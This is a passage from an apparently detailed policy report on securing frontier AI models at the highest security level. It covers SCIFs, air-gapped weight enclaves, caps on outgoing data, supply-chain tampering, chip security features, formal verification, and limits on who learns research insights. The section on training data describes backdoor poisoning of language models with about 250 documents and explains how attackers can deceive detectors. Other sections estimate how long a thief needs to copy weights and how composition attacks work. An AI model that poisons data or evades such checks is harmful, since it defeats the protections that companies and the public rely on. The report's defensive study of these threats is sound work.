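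The rules for ordinary SCIFs are changing too. In January 2025 ODNI told agencies to identify the upgrades existing SCIFs needed and complete them by the end of 2028. In May 2026 the National Counterintelligence and Security Center withdrew the requirement for upgrade plans, according to the property firm Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission*. The 2021 specification still applies, but a revision is coming that will also cover existing SCIFs. It will probably require more radio shielding. Since shielding is much easier to install before the walls are finished, anyone building now should include it.

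ICD 705 also does not protect against bombs. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Sites inside the United States are much harder to reach. A company could keep a second copy of its models elsewhere in case it lost a site, but this would give thieves a second target.

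### Zones, air gap and weight enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues divide a company's premises into Red Zones and Black Zones. A Black Zone, such as a reception area or a sales office, has no network path to protected information. Red Zones are built to ICD 705 and contain all the protected network's hardware and every desk from which staff can use it. Both kinds of zone may be in the same building. An air gap separates the protected network from the internet and all other outside networks.

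The systems with direct access to the weights run in weight enclaves inside this network. These include the systems for training a model, running it and studying its internal workings. Enclaves run only tested and cryptographically signed code, and nobody may program interactively in them. Researchers and AI models that do research also need to try out unfinished code. They can do this elsewhere on the protected network, in confined environments with limited privileges, where a faulty or malicious experiment has no direct access to the weights.

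Data from outside first goes to a physically separate staging area and stays there until it passes automated screening. People review whatever the screening flags.

The protected network may link several sites, for instance an office in San Francisco and a data centre in another state, which should make it easier to keep staff. The co-leader of the SL5 Task Force said in a 2025 conference talk that moving frontier engineers to data centres in the desert would be "extremely hard to pull off" (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*). But the cables between sites run through territory the company does not control, so the traffic passes through two encryption devices in series at each end, each from a different manufacturer. An attacker who finds a flaw in one device still can't read the data unless the other has the same flaw, for example because both manufacturers used the same faulty component.

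The NSA certifies encryption devices to a higher standard than the one in the draft, but only government agencies and their contractors can get them. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that AI companies use these devices if the government cooperates.

An air-gapped network that spans several cities is weaker than one confined to a single building, because a foreign intelligence service can tap the cable between sites and record everything that passes through it. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any long-distance link can withstand a capable state, even with two encryptors. If none can, researchers will have to work where the computers are.

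The air gap also prevents a company from selling online access to its protected models. Thiergart and colleagues expect this to matter less by the time SL5 becomes necessary, because companies will then earn more by using their best models for internal research than by selling access to them. Companies could still sell access to weaker models running in ordinary data centres. But the air gap would be very expensive for a company that depends on revenue from its newest model.

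### What one enclave per site does to training

Each weight enclave must be in a single facility, normally one building, though a compact campus might qualify because the draft also has rules for enclave traffic between buildings. A company may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly. It must use encrypted drives to transfer anything too large for an enclave's limit on outgoing data.

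This is a serious problem for companies that spread one training run over several sites, which they do partly because a single site may not have enough electricity. Each site trains on part of the data, and the sites then exchange updates so that they all continue with the same model. A full update can be about as large as the model.

A van can easily carry the data. If it takes five hours to deliver a 2-terabyte update, the average speed is about 890 megabits per second, as fast as a good office connection. The difficulty is the delay, because a training run that needed 10,000 exchanges would take 27 years with one van a day.

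Training would therefore have to work with far fewer exchanges. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could do reinforcement learning separately and combine their results once a day by physical delivery. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. They acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible under their rule. The company would then have to train a smaller model or put all the necessary power and chips in one place, which takes longer and gives an attacker a single target. The rule may well be the most expensive requirement in the draft, and Thiergart and colleagues have asked for evidence and ideas that might let them change it.

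### The limit on outgoing data

The last defence of the weights is a cap on how fast data can leave an enclave. Hardware has to enforce it, since an attacker who has taken over the software could switch off a software limit. Thiergart and colleagues leave each company to set the cap based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

A 2-terabyte model is 16 trillion bits, and dividing this by the speed of the connection gives the time a thief needs to copy it. The table also shows how many AI agents could send their work out of the enclave at the same speed, assuming each writes 50 tokens per second at four bytes per token.

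| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Agents that can send out their work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 625,000 |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 62,500 |
| 16 megabits per second | 11.6 days | 10,000 |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 625 |

If data can leave the facility at 1 gigabit per second, a thief could steal the model weights overnight. At 1 megabit per second, the theft would take six months, which gives the security team time to notice, and by then the company may have a better model. But a company that wants 10,000 agents working on its research would have to accept a limit high enough for a thief to steal the weights in under two weeks.

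These times assume that the thief uses the whole connection. A thief who uses only a tenth of it to avoid notice needs ten times as long. But a thief can also compress the weights by storing each number less precisely. Compressing them to a quarter of their size would cut 185 days to 46, though it would somewhat reduce the quality of the stolen model. If five enclaves hold the same model, a thief who has got into all five can take a fifth from each and finish in 37 days. The company should therefore set a single limit that covers all copies together.

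The cap protects only against the theft of very large amounts of data. At 1 megabit per second, a page of text describing a research method can be sent out in about a fortieth of a second, and an encryption key is much smaller. The cap also does not stop an employee from walking out with a drive. An attacker can avoid it by sending data through another channel, such as a hidden transmitter, which is one reason the enclave also needs shielding.

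A slow connection does not prevent distillation either, because even the slowest in the table can carry 2.7 billion tokens a day. The six Chinese firms that American agencies accused in September allegedly took billions of tokens in all, so a few days of an enclave's ordinary output could be as useful to someone copying the model. The rest of the protected network has to keep this output from leaving the company.

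Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to get more useful work through a narrow connection. The enclave can discard a model's written reasoning and send only the answer, or combine many results into one. The protected model can also write just the plan for an experiment and leave the details to weaker models outside. Alternatively, the company can move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, but this puts more software, any of which may have flaws, next to the weights. The approach assumes that a model is much larger than the output the company needs from it. This is reasonable for answers and code, but it could fail for a model that produces video or huge quantities of training data for its successor.

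### RAND's design for running finished models

Running a trained model (inference) is easier to secure than training one, because the software can stay the same and little data has to go in or out. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) sets out a design for data centres that do only inference, with the aim of meeting SL5.

The design divides the centre into strictly separate parts, so that an attacker who breaks into one does not automatically control the others. Data diodes connect the parts. These are hardware devices that let data travel in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other. An attacker who takes over the computer at the receiving end physically cannot send anything back through the diode.

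Data still has to pass between the parts, since questions must reach the model and answers must come out. RAND wants formal verification of the protocols that govern these exchanges, a mathematical proof that they behave as specified whatever data they receive. Such proofs are laborious for large programs, so RAND would keep each component minimal and give it a single purpose. A proof does not help if the specification is wrong or the chips have been tampered with. A diode that lets answers out could also let weights out, so such a centre would still need a limit on outgoing data.

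RAND accepts that the limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. Researchers who change their code every day, for example, could not work in such a centre. RAND recommends the centres for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects.

RAND says such a centre can be built today with proven technologies. In 2024 it judged SL5 unattainable for the time being, and its view has changed only for the narrower task of running a finished model. Nobody will know whether the technologies work together as intended until somebody builds a centre and skilled attackers test it. RAND recommends starting detailed design and prototypes now, but its summary of the study gives no cost or construction time.

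### Converting, using a government site or building new

Converting an existing data centre may be the fastest option, because the site already has power, cooling and chips. The SCIF rules let builders keep existing brick or concrete walls that are strong enough. However, Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) warn in *Leasing SCIF Space*, a briefing from the law firm Holland & Knight, that retrofitting may cost more than rebuilding because the shielding has to be part of the structure. The occupants also have to move out during the work, which for an AI company could mean switching off billions of dollars' worth of chips for months. A foreign intelligence service may also have hidden something in the building years ago, when nobody was screening the construction workers.

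A military base or national laboratory already has fences and armed guards. Under the SCIF rules, these count as an outer layer of security, and guards already on site can more easily reach an alarm within five minutes. However, the site may lack enough electricity for a large data centre and may be far from where the engineers live.

A new building gives the owner the most control, because they can choose a defensible site, design the shielding and pipes together, and guard the materials before they go into the walls. The specification recommends American companies and American citizens for this work. Permanent residents may also take part, but the accrediting official has to arrange extra precautions for foreign workers. A large data centre can need thousands of builders, compared with only a few for a small SCIF, so finding and screening enough of them would be a large project.

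A government site seems best for a small pilot, because guards are already in place and power is less of a problem at that scale. For a large training centre, a new building is probably worth the wait, perhaps on government land. Converting an existing building makes most sense for researchers' protected offices, since these are similar to the SCIFs that contractors already build, and a company can move people out more easily than servers.

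### Nevo's three stages

Nevo proposes starting with a feasibility study by the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They would examine which government and commercial sites could be converted, write detailed construction requirements, and settle who has the legal authority to build and run the centres.

In the second stage, the Pentagon or the Department of Energy would fund or build the small pilot facilities for running models. Engineers could test individual parts of SL5 there and train staff while mistakes are still easy to correct. RAND's design would suit this stage well and could become part of the computing roadmap in NSPM-11.

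The third stage is building the full-scale centres. The government would own them and run them in partnership with private organisations, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The Pentagon would be responsible for physical security and the intelligence agencies for counterintelligence. AI companies, chip makers, cloud providers and specialised builders would help design the centres.

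The order is sensible, because a flaw that engineers find in a pilot could cost billions to correct in a full-scale centre. But even a successful pilot for running models would tell the builders little about training, which raises the hardest questions. Training uses far more power, needs frequent software changes and may have to span several sites. It would be better to add a small training experiment to the second stage, even if the resulting model were useless, to find out how much work the enclave rules prevent.

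Nevo envisages a national effort of two to three years for everything in the essay, which covers hardware, software and staff as well as facilities. That could be enough time for the study and the pilots. It is unlikely to be enough for full-scale centres if work on them starts only after the pilots succeed, unless the government secures land and electricity in the meantime.

### How long building and accreditation take

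Cushman & Wakefield estimate that planning, building and accrediting an ordinary SCIF takes 12 to 24 months or longer. Adamo Security finds that even the smallest project very rarely takes less than six months from bidding to moving in. Stolley and colleagues write that accreditation alone typically takes 12 to 18 months, and possibly longer as demand grows. All three firms advise or build for people who need SCIFs, so they have a reason to urge an early start, and none publishes the data behind its estimate. But they agree that a SCIF usually takes a year or more.

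The estimates should not be added together, because accreditation starts long before the building is finished. In the process Brown and colleagues describe, the owner first needs a sponsoring official. Before asking builders for proposals, the project team assesses the risks, drafts a construction security plan, fills in a TEMPEST checklist and obtains approval for the concept. The official must also approve the final design before work begins. Interim accreditation, tests and the installation of computers and furniture follow construction, and a last review leads to final accreditation. The official may refuse a finished room that departs from the approved plan, so Brown and colleagues advise contractors to follow the drawings rather than their own reading of ICD 705.

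An AI company that follows the SL5 draft does not have to wait for a government official to accredit its building, because its own security chief does so. This could save months, but the person who approves the building works for a company that wants to start using it quickly. The company would still need a government-accredited SCIF for any classified threat intelligence it received.

Some companies may be able to borrow secure space. The Pentagon plans to produce about 50 mobile SCIFs for defence companies (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon kicks off pursuit of mobile SCIFs to aid defense companies*). A mobile SCIF could hold a briefing or a few analysts, but not a data centre. Buying one privately may not save time, because the National Counterintelligence and Security Center cautions that manufacturers' claims about ready-to-accredit units may be inaccurate.

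Large data centres can be built quickly when security rules do not slow the work. xAI says that in 2024 it turned a disused factory in Memphis into its Colossus data centre in 122 days, after others had told it to expect 24 months. The project is a poor guide to how long an SL5 facility would take, because its builders did not have to shield the halls or wait for an official to accredit the site. But it suggests that a determined company can shorten ordinary construction, and that approvals, shielding and specialised parts would then take up most of the time.

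Parts may be the hardest of these to speed up. Stolley and colleagues expect delays for vault doors, special seals and the foil that blocks radio waves. Transformers and generators already take a long time to arrive, and many come from China. A 2025 report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* predicts that Chinese suppliers will delay shipments further if China wants the equipment for its own data centres. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends discouraging data centres from buying Chinese components, which would reduce this dependence but initially lengthen waits at other suppliers.

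The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Building even a very small SCIF takes at least about six months, so a company could meet this target only if its data centre and protected offices were already built when it decided.

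## Securing the chips, software and suppliers

A foreign intelligence service that cannot enter a secure building may be able to alter the equipment before it arrives. RAND's list of past attacks through suppliers includes Crypto AG, a Swiss company that the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned. Dozens of governments used its machines for decades to encrypt secret messages. An AI company has far more suppliers than a government cipher office, and it also uses software and training data from thousands of outsiders.

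### From design to installation

An accelerator, the specialised chip that trains and runs AI models, passes through many companies. A firm such as Nvidia designs it, using software and ready-made circuit blocks from other firms. TSMC etches the circuits into silicon wafers, usually at plants in Taiwan. A packaging plant joins the processor to memory chips, often from South Korea. Other companies build the result into a server, load the firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls a device) and ship the server to the data centre. At every stage, an attacker could alter the hardware or study it to prepare a later attack.

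| Stage | What an attacker could alter | What an attacker could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Add a hidden circuit or weaken a security feature | The whole design and its weak points |
| Fabrication | Change the circuits as the factory makes them | The design and the size of an order |
| Packaging and testing | Swap a component or pass a chip that should fail | How the chip behaves and which faults are common |
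| Server assembly | Load altered firmware or fit a compromised controller | How the servers and their network fit together |
| Shipping and storage | Open a crate and exchange parts | Where the equipment is going |
| Installation and repair | Attach a small device or fit an altered spare part | Data left on parts that technicians remove |

A hidden circuit is very hard to find, but adding one takes great skill because it must not break the chip or show up in tests. Firmware is easier to alter because a hacker may be able to do it remotely. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, singles out the baseboard management controller, a small, cheap chip that monitors a server's temperature and power. It keeps working when the server is off, and it can read the firmware that links the hardware to the operating system. One Taiwanese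 company, ASPEED, makes 70 per cent of these controllers, so an attacker who compromised ASPEED could reach a large share of the world's AI servers.

Moving one stage of chip production to the United States leaves the others exposed. Harris and Harris estimated in 2025 that TSMC's Arizona factory could make about 11.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips a year if it made nothing else. But almost all of TSMC's packaging capacity for such chips was in Taiwan, so chips made in Arizona would have to go there for packaging and then return. Harris and Harris expected a packaging plant in Arizona to be finished in 2028, with about a tenth of TSMC's packaging capacity by then.

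Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, most of them unnamed, and redacted many details. Outsiders therefore can't check their most alarming claim, that inspection cannot protect a data centre against a state that controls much of the supply chain. The Daily Beast reports that Anthropic wrote in July 2025 that backdoors "periodically" turn up in Chinese products in the AI supply chain. Neither account identifies an accelerator that a state has altered. Opportunities to tamper with the supply chain are well documented, but there is little documentation of how often anyone has used them.

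### Compartmentalised supply chains

Protecting research insights against the most capable states could require a compartmentalised supply chain, according to RAND, which adds that some measures at this level might need government support and years of preparation. The aim is that no supplier knows or controls enough to do serious damage. This involves four practices:

- **Separate suppliers.** Different companies make and service different parts, so a spy in one company cannot compromise the whole system.
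- **Concealed end use.** The supplier does not learn that an order is for a frontier AI company's secure site.
- **Need-to-know specifications.** Each company receives only the drawings and figures for its own part.
- **Controlled custody.** Named people and seals account for each part from the factory to the server rack.

Keeping orders secret protects research as well as hardware. A competitor that learned a company had requested an unusual amount of memory or an unusual network could infer how the company intends to train its next model.

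The most detailed custody plans come from research on international AI agreements, where rival states would have to trust the same chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes tamper-evident packaging, overseers and cameras in the factory, and machines that can make only the approved design. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping the power on during transport, because a chip that erases its secrets when somebody opens it may need electricity to detect the intrusion.

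Concealment works best for small, common parts. If a company buys server controllers anonymously from ordinary stock, an attacker would have to tamper with thousands of other customers' controllers too, and any of those customers might notice. A company can hardly hide an order for hundreds of thousands of accelerators, because few companies buy so many. Special security features also reveal that a chip is meant for a secure site. Chip makers could avoid this by building the features into every chip they sell.

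Compartmentalisation raises costs, because a company that splits its orders loses bulk discounts and has to vet more suppliers. It also restricts choice, which is already limited for the most advanced accelerators because TSMC makes nearly all of the processors, whichever company designed them.

Delay may be the largest cost of securing the chips. Suppose a company buys 100,000 accelerators at $30,000 each and expects to use them for three years. If inspection and controlled shipping delay installation by three months, the company loses a twelfth of the chips' useful life, or $250 million of the purchase price. It also falls three months behind any competitor that skips the checks.

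### Security features on the chip

An accelerator receives its work from an ordinary processor, the host, which also runs the operating system. In a normal server, an attacker who takes over the host can often read the accelerator's memory, including model weights. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to protect the weights even if the host is compromised. The accelerator would receive encrypted data, block the host's access to the relevant memory, decrypt the data, do its calculations and encrypt the results before restoring access.

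This requires several features, which the table compares with those of commercial chips up to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The point about the missing security module comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), and the rest comes from Thiergart and colleagues.

| Feature | How it works | Commercial chips |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in identity key | The maker embeds a secret key, with which the chip proves its identity and the firmware it started with | Nvidia's chips lack a dedicated security module and use a more general processor |
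| Memory the host cannot read | The accelerator decides what the host may see | On Blackwell, this depends on a protected area of the host's processor |
| Encrypted links | Chips encrypt everything they send each other | Protection varies between products |
| Tamper protection | The chip detects physical interference and can erase its secrets | Makers do not promise to withstand physical attacks |
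| Approved programs only | The chip rejects any program without a valid signature | On Blackwell, this check also depends on the host's processor |

Tamper protection is especially difficult because a chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. The protection must therefore cover the processing cores and the memory, which take up most of the package, as well as the small area that stores the keys.

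Signatures also do not stop an attacker from running approved programs in the wrong order. If one program copies numbers from one part of the memory to another, and a second sends finished answers to the host, an attacker could use the first to copy the weights to the place reserved for answers and the second to send them out. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack, and the chips they examined have no defence against it. In a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC, the firmware checks that tasks run in an approved sequence. Alternatively, engineers could merge many small programs into a few large ones and verify that these cannot leak data, alone or in combination. An AI company could do this without the chip maker's help, but its software would become harder to write and change.

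### Why customers have to ask years ahead

Most of these features have to be in the design before tapeout, when the chip maker sends the final design to the factory, because circuits can't be added to a finished chip. Customers therefore have to request them while engineers are still choosing the chip's basic architecture.

As a rough estimate, this happens two to three years before tapeout, and making, testing and installing the chips takes about another year. A request made early in 2027 would then produce protected chips in 2030 or 2031. A request that missed one generation would have to wait for the next, perhaps two years later. The SL5 Task Force wants SL5 security to be possible by 2028 or 2029, so the chip makers would already have to be working on the features. Thiergart and colleagues list whether such chips will arrive in time as an open question.

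Chip makers have commercial reasons to resist adding security features. Security circuits take up space that could be used to make the chip faster, and encryption can slow the links between chips. A hardware security expert quoted in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* called it "very difficult" to persuade chip companies to give up performance for security. AI companies are among the largest customers and could insist on these features, but each would worry about getting slower chips than its competitors. A government could help by requiring the features across the industry or by promising to buy many protected chips.

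Nevo wants the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to pay for the early development of new protections, at least until a component works in realistic test conditions. That stage is still well short of a product. Government laboratories would also provide test sites where specialists try to break into AI hardware.

Until protected chips are available, a company has to rely more on secure buildings, guards and two-person rules. These make a physical attack on a chip much harder, but they do little to protect against a chip altered in the factory.

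### Checking the suppliers

For most supplier checks, Thiergart and colleagues refer companies to SP 800-161, NIST's guide to supply chain security. The company starts by listing its direct suppliers, recording what each one provides, which systems use it and how critical it is. Even a simple product should count as critical if it can reach something important. RAND notes that thieves got into the American retailer Target through its heating and ventilation system and stole the financial details of 110 million customers. A similar list for AI systems, often called an AI bill of materials, covers components such as datasets and software libraries. *AI Supply Chain*, from Oxford's cybersecurity centre (GCSCC), discusses the idea.

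The company then limits critical purchases to approved manufacturers, which it keeps reassessing. It also screens the suppliers' staff who work on critical components and gives them sensitivity levels like those of its own employees. If it cannot trust any supplier of a component, it may have to develop that component itself.

Contracts must oblige each supplier to impose the same rules on its subcontractors, and so on down the chain. The rules become harder to enforce at every step, because the AI company has no contract with its supplier's supplier and may not know its name. A large manufacturer may also refuse to let a customer's inspectors into its factory, particularly if other buyers are waiting.

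Finally, the company inspects deliveries with X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. Thiergart and colleagues require testing a sample of accelerators, for instance to confirm that the host cannot read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

Sampling is good at catching widespread tampering. If one chip in 100 has been altered, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip. But an attacker may need to alter only a few. If ten chips in a delivery of 100,000 are altered, the same sample has a 3 per cent chance of including one, and the company would have to test about 26,000 chips to reach 95 per cent. The test also has to detect the alteration. Comparing a chip's circuits with the design in full detail usually means grinding the chip away layer by layer, which destroys it.

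Inspection is therefore most useful against counterfeits, crude additions and mass tampering. If a few chips have been skilfully altered, it helps more to limit what they can do, for example by encrypting the data they handle and capping the traffic that leaves the weight enclave.

### The Trusted Foundry

The United States has tried to secure a chip supply before. In 2004 the Pentagon and the NSA began paying IBM to make chips for weapons and intelligence equipment in American factories, using staff with security clearances. This arrangement, the Trusted Foundry programme, kept secret designs out of foreign hands, controlled who had custody of the chips and guaranteed that a commercial factory would accept small military orders. It started quickly because IBM's factories already existed. Over the following decade, the government accredited several dozen other companies for work such as design,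 packaging and testing.

The programme covered mainly custom chips, while many ordinary chips in the same equipment still came from the world market. It also didn't solve the underlying problem, which was that the military needed secure factories but bought too few chips to pay for modern ones, and commercial production was moving abroad. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned of "a major integrated circuit supply dilemma", according to the National Academies' *The Growing Threat to Air Force Mission-Critical Electronics* (2019). The United States' share of the world's chipmaking capacity fell from 16 per cent in 2007 to 10 per cent in 2022, according to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024).

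For the most advanced chips, the programme depended on one company. In 2015 IBM handed its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, which was owned by an Abu Dhabi government investment fund. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing the smallest transistors and stayed with the 14 and 12 nanometre generations, which it had begun producing around 2016. By the time TSMC reached 2 nanometres at the end of 2025, the trusted supplier was about ten years behind. The National Academies warned that concern about supply chain security was pushing the Pentagon towards technology "years (or decades)" out of date.

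A frontier AI company could not accept such a gap, because older chips need far more electricity and space to do the same work. A separate secure factory for accelerators would therefore probably fail in the same way. Adding security to a factory that also serves commercial customers would be better, because their orders pay for new equipment. The Commerce Department took this approach in 2024, when it awarded Intel up to $3 billion to make advanced chips for the government.

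The old model suits simpler parts, such as server controllers and the security chips in network encryptors. These do not need the smallest transistors, so a trusted factory ten years behind the leading edge could make them. Harris and Harris want a simple American controller that specialists can easily audit, and they want the government to guarantee purchases. Private companies can use the Trusted Foundry only for government contracts, but Thiergart and colleagues suggest it could supply some SL5 components if the government cooperates.

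### Auditing the software

Attackers can also reach a company through its software, much of which comes from outsiders. RAND describes how somebody put a malicious package into a test version of PyTorch, a common tool for building AI models, and extracted sensitive data from the systems that installed it. RAND also cites a survey in which 48 per cent of open-source codebases contained at least one known high-risk flaw.

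Nevo says the codebases of leading AI companies can run to billions of lines, and wants the NSA and its partners to share their methods for auditing source code and compiled programs. Auditing both matters because an attacker who controls the build process can add code to the program that isn't in the source. AI has made auditing much cheaper, as Hacktron's researchers showed when they used Claude to find their way into OpenAI. But an audit only covers the code as it was on one day, and engineers and AI agents change it constantly.

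A list of approved software can keep unknown code out. The Pentagon already maintains a collection of vetted software called Iron Bank. Harris and Harris want to extend such lists to the libraries that AI companies use, with enough reviewers to keep up with research. RAND's SL5 measures are stricter, allowing only software that the company develops itself or gets from an extremely reliable source. No company could rewrite everything it uses, which is a strong reason to run as little software as possible near the weights.

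Nevo also proposes rewriting software automatically. DARPA's TRACTOR programme is developing ways to translate programs from C, an old and widely used language, into Rust, which prevents most memory errors. Attackers often exploit these errors to take control of a program. However, a faithful translation would preserve any deliberate backdoor in the original code.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification gives more certainty than an audit. Engineers specify exactly what a program should and should never do. A computer then checks a mathematical proof that the program complies for every input the proof covers, whereas an ordinary test tries only some inputs.

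The best-known example is seL4, the kernel (or core) of an operating system. Verifying its roughly 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years. At that rate, a billion lines would take 2.3 million person-years. Most companies therefore saw formal verification as a method for aircraft controls and encryption.

AI is making formal software verification more feasible. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a joint project with Theorem. In some cases, Claude first repaired bugs it had found.

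The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification says, so it covers more than the proofs Anthropic describes, which are of particular security properties. In Anthropic's example, a proof shows that test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. These programs do one thing at a time and run on RISC-V chips. The proof does not cover longer inputs, programs that run several tasks at once, or versions compiled for the types of processor that most AI servers use. It also does not show that the library gives correct answers.

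A bigger limitation is that a program proven to be memory-safe can still contain a deliberate backdoor. For example, a library could handle memory correctly while secretly sending the weights to an attacker. To rule this out, engineers would have to specify where data may go and prove that the program sends it nowhere else. Every proof about software also assumes that the hardware works as described, which an altered chip might not do.

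Even so, the new proofs matter a great deal for SL5 because its most critical programs can be small. A company could verify the firmware that controls access to memory, the software that checks signatures and the programs that let data into and out of an enclave. As AI takes over writing proofs, the scarce skill will probably be deciding what to prove. Nevo wants DARPA to start a verification programme for frontier AI systems, with tools that companies can use without specialists. This looks much more practical than it did in 2025.

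### Screening training data

Attackers can also tamper with training data. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to screen everything a model might read, including text, images, code and configuration files, with the strictest checks for training data and code that runs critical systems. Companies would keep samples of the attacks they find, and record which version of the detector screened each dataset so that they can rescan it when detection improves.

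No detector can reliably find poisoned documents yet, partly because they can look harmless to screeners who do not know the attacker's trigger. A detector may be an AI model, and attackers can learn to deceive it by practising on similar models.

An attacker can also poison a model with very few documents. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. But the number of documents needed barely rose with model size, so an attacker may not need to control a noticeable share of the training data.

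Suppose a company screens 10 billion documents, 250 of them poisoned. If the detector wrongly flags one harmless document in 1,000, people have to review 10 million false alarms. Reviewing them at a minute each would keep 83 people busy for a year. If the detector catches 95 per cent of poisoned documents, an attacker who expects this can plant 5,000 so that about 250 get through.

Companies can reduce the risk by taking less data from sources that anyone can edit and by testing finished models for strange behaviour. Neither measure guarantees that a model is free of tampering. Nobody has found a method that does, so governments can't supply one, but they could pay for research on detection.

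### Mapping, approved lists and reserves

Nevo makes three proposals for the government's own role. The first is for the Commerce Department to lead an effort to map the AI supply chain. This would trace components from manufacture to use, including shipping routes, and identify parts with only one source, parts from hostile countries and possible alternatives. IAPS recommends something similar, and the advocacy group ARI (2026) points out that the AI sector still lacks asset mapping and common protection standards.

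Mapping the supply chain is the easiest of the three to justify. It costs little compared with new factories, and officials need the results to decide which parts to replace. The government is also better placed than any one company to draw the map, because it can combine information that suppliers would not give a competitor's customer. The main danger is that the map becomes too large to finish. *Supply chain*, an Atlantic Council brief (Brackett, 2026), calls defining the scope of the AI supply chain a pressing challenge. Officials could begin with accelerators, server controllers, network equipment and transformers. They would also have to guard the map, since it would show an attacker where altering a single part could do the most harm.

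The second proposal is a list of trusted suppliers that meet strict security standards. One thorough government check could replace many weaker ones by individual companies, and it could draw on classified intelligence about a supplier's owners and staff. But foreign spies could also use the list to choose which companies to infiltrate. Crypto AG would have been on the approved lists of dozens of governments. A list with only one supplier for an important part would repeat the weakness of the Trusted Foundry, so the government should aim for at least two. It should also keep checking suppliers after approving them.

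Nevo's third idea is a reserve of critical components, similar to the American oil reserve. It would help if China stopped deliveries or an attacker destroyed equipment. According to TIME, Harris and Harris claim that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. They redacted the method, so the figures are hard to judge. But if most of the $2 billion went on chips with a three-year life, such a stoppage would waste roughly $300 million to $650 million of their value, much more than spare transformers and cooling parts would cost.

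Stockpiling accelerators makes little sense. Chips worth $1 billion with a useful life of three years lose about $330 million in value each year they sit in a warehouse. Transformers, generators and pumps are much better candidates because they last for decades and are slow to replace. Storage also gives inspectors time to examine equipment before anyone needs it. The government would have to choose suppliers carefully, because a stockpile of Chinese transformers would protect against a halt in deliveries but not against a backdoor already inside them.

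## Limiting who knows the research methods

Secure buildings and trusted chips protect machines and files, but not what researchers know. The main way to protect research insights is therefore to let fewer people learn them. This interferes with research more directly than physical security does, because researchers rely on sharing ideas with each other.

### Why know-how is harder to protect than weights

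A cap on outgoing data can stop model weights from leaking, but not an idea that many people know and can explain in a conversation. Some insights are bulky, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, but the attention mechanism, on which most current language models depend, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. RAND found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

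Employees can also take what they know to a competitor when they change jobs, and California does not enforce agreements that bar them from joining one. Nondisclosure agreements are valid there, but former employees may not realise which parts of their knowledge are secret. Someone who remembers only that an approach failed can save a new employer months of work.

Intelligence services also train people in elicitation, which means steering a friendly conversation so that the other person reveals something without noticing. AI researchers are good targets because they like discussing technical problems and meet strangers at conferences who also enjoy this.

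### RAND's five levels for insights

RAND based its study on a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, follow-up interviews and a review of published cases. Twenty experts took part in the workshop, half remotely. They judged which attacks were feasible for each of RAND's five grades of attacker and how well defences would work. RAND then calculated "gap scores", the difference between the strength of the attackers and that of the defences, and adjusted the levels where the defences looked too weak or excessive.

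The study lists 44 ways to obtain insights, 38 of which come from RAND's earlier work on weights. The six additions include elicitation, former employees, reading over someone's shoulder, and watching or listening to a building from outside. The experts thought even amateurs could use several of the 44, including taking advantage of careless former employees and exposed passwords.

The five insight security levels (ISLs) follow the same pattern as the levels for weights, and each assumes that the company already protects its weights appropriately.

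| Level | Examples of what it adds | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intruders; test models kept off the public internet | Very little |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers | Little |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords and lists of members; no personal devices; monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
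| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; an air gap; searches at the exit; review of publications and foreign travel | Severe |
| ISL5 | Government clearances or an equivalent; one compartment per person; no remote work; SCIF-standard buildings, possibly with living quarters | Security takes priority even when systems are down |

RAND thinks many AI developers have probably put the measures for ISL1 and ISL2 in place already. This is a guess made without inspections, and it may be too optimistic, because the study's own illustration of "current best practice" is a company at ISL1, where any employee who logs in can read any team's research. ISL3 would be new to many AI companies but familiar to defence contractors.

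The largest gap is between ISL3 and the two levels above it, which would change how a company works and might require government help. ISL5, for example, limits the most sensitive insights to people cleared by a single country, which would exclude many of the researchers who discovered them.

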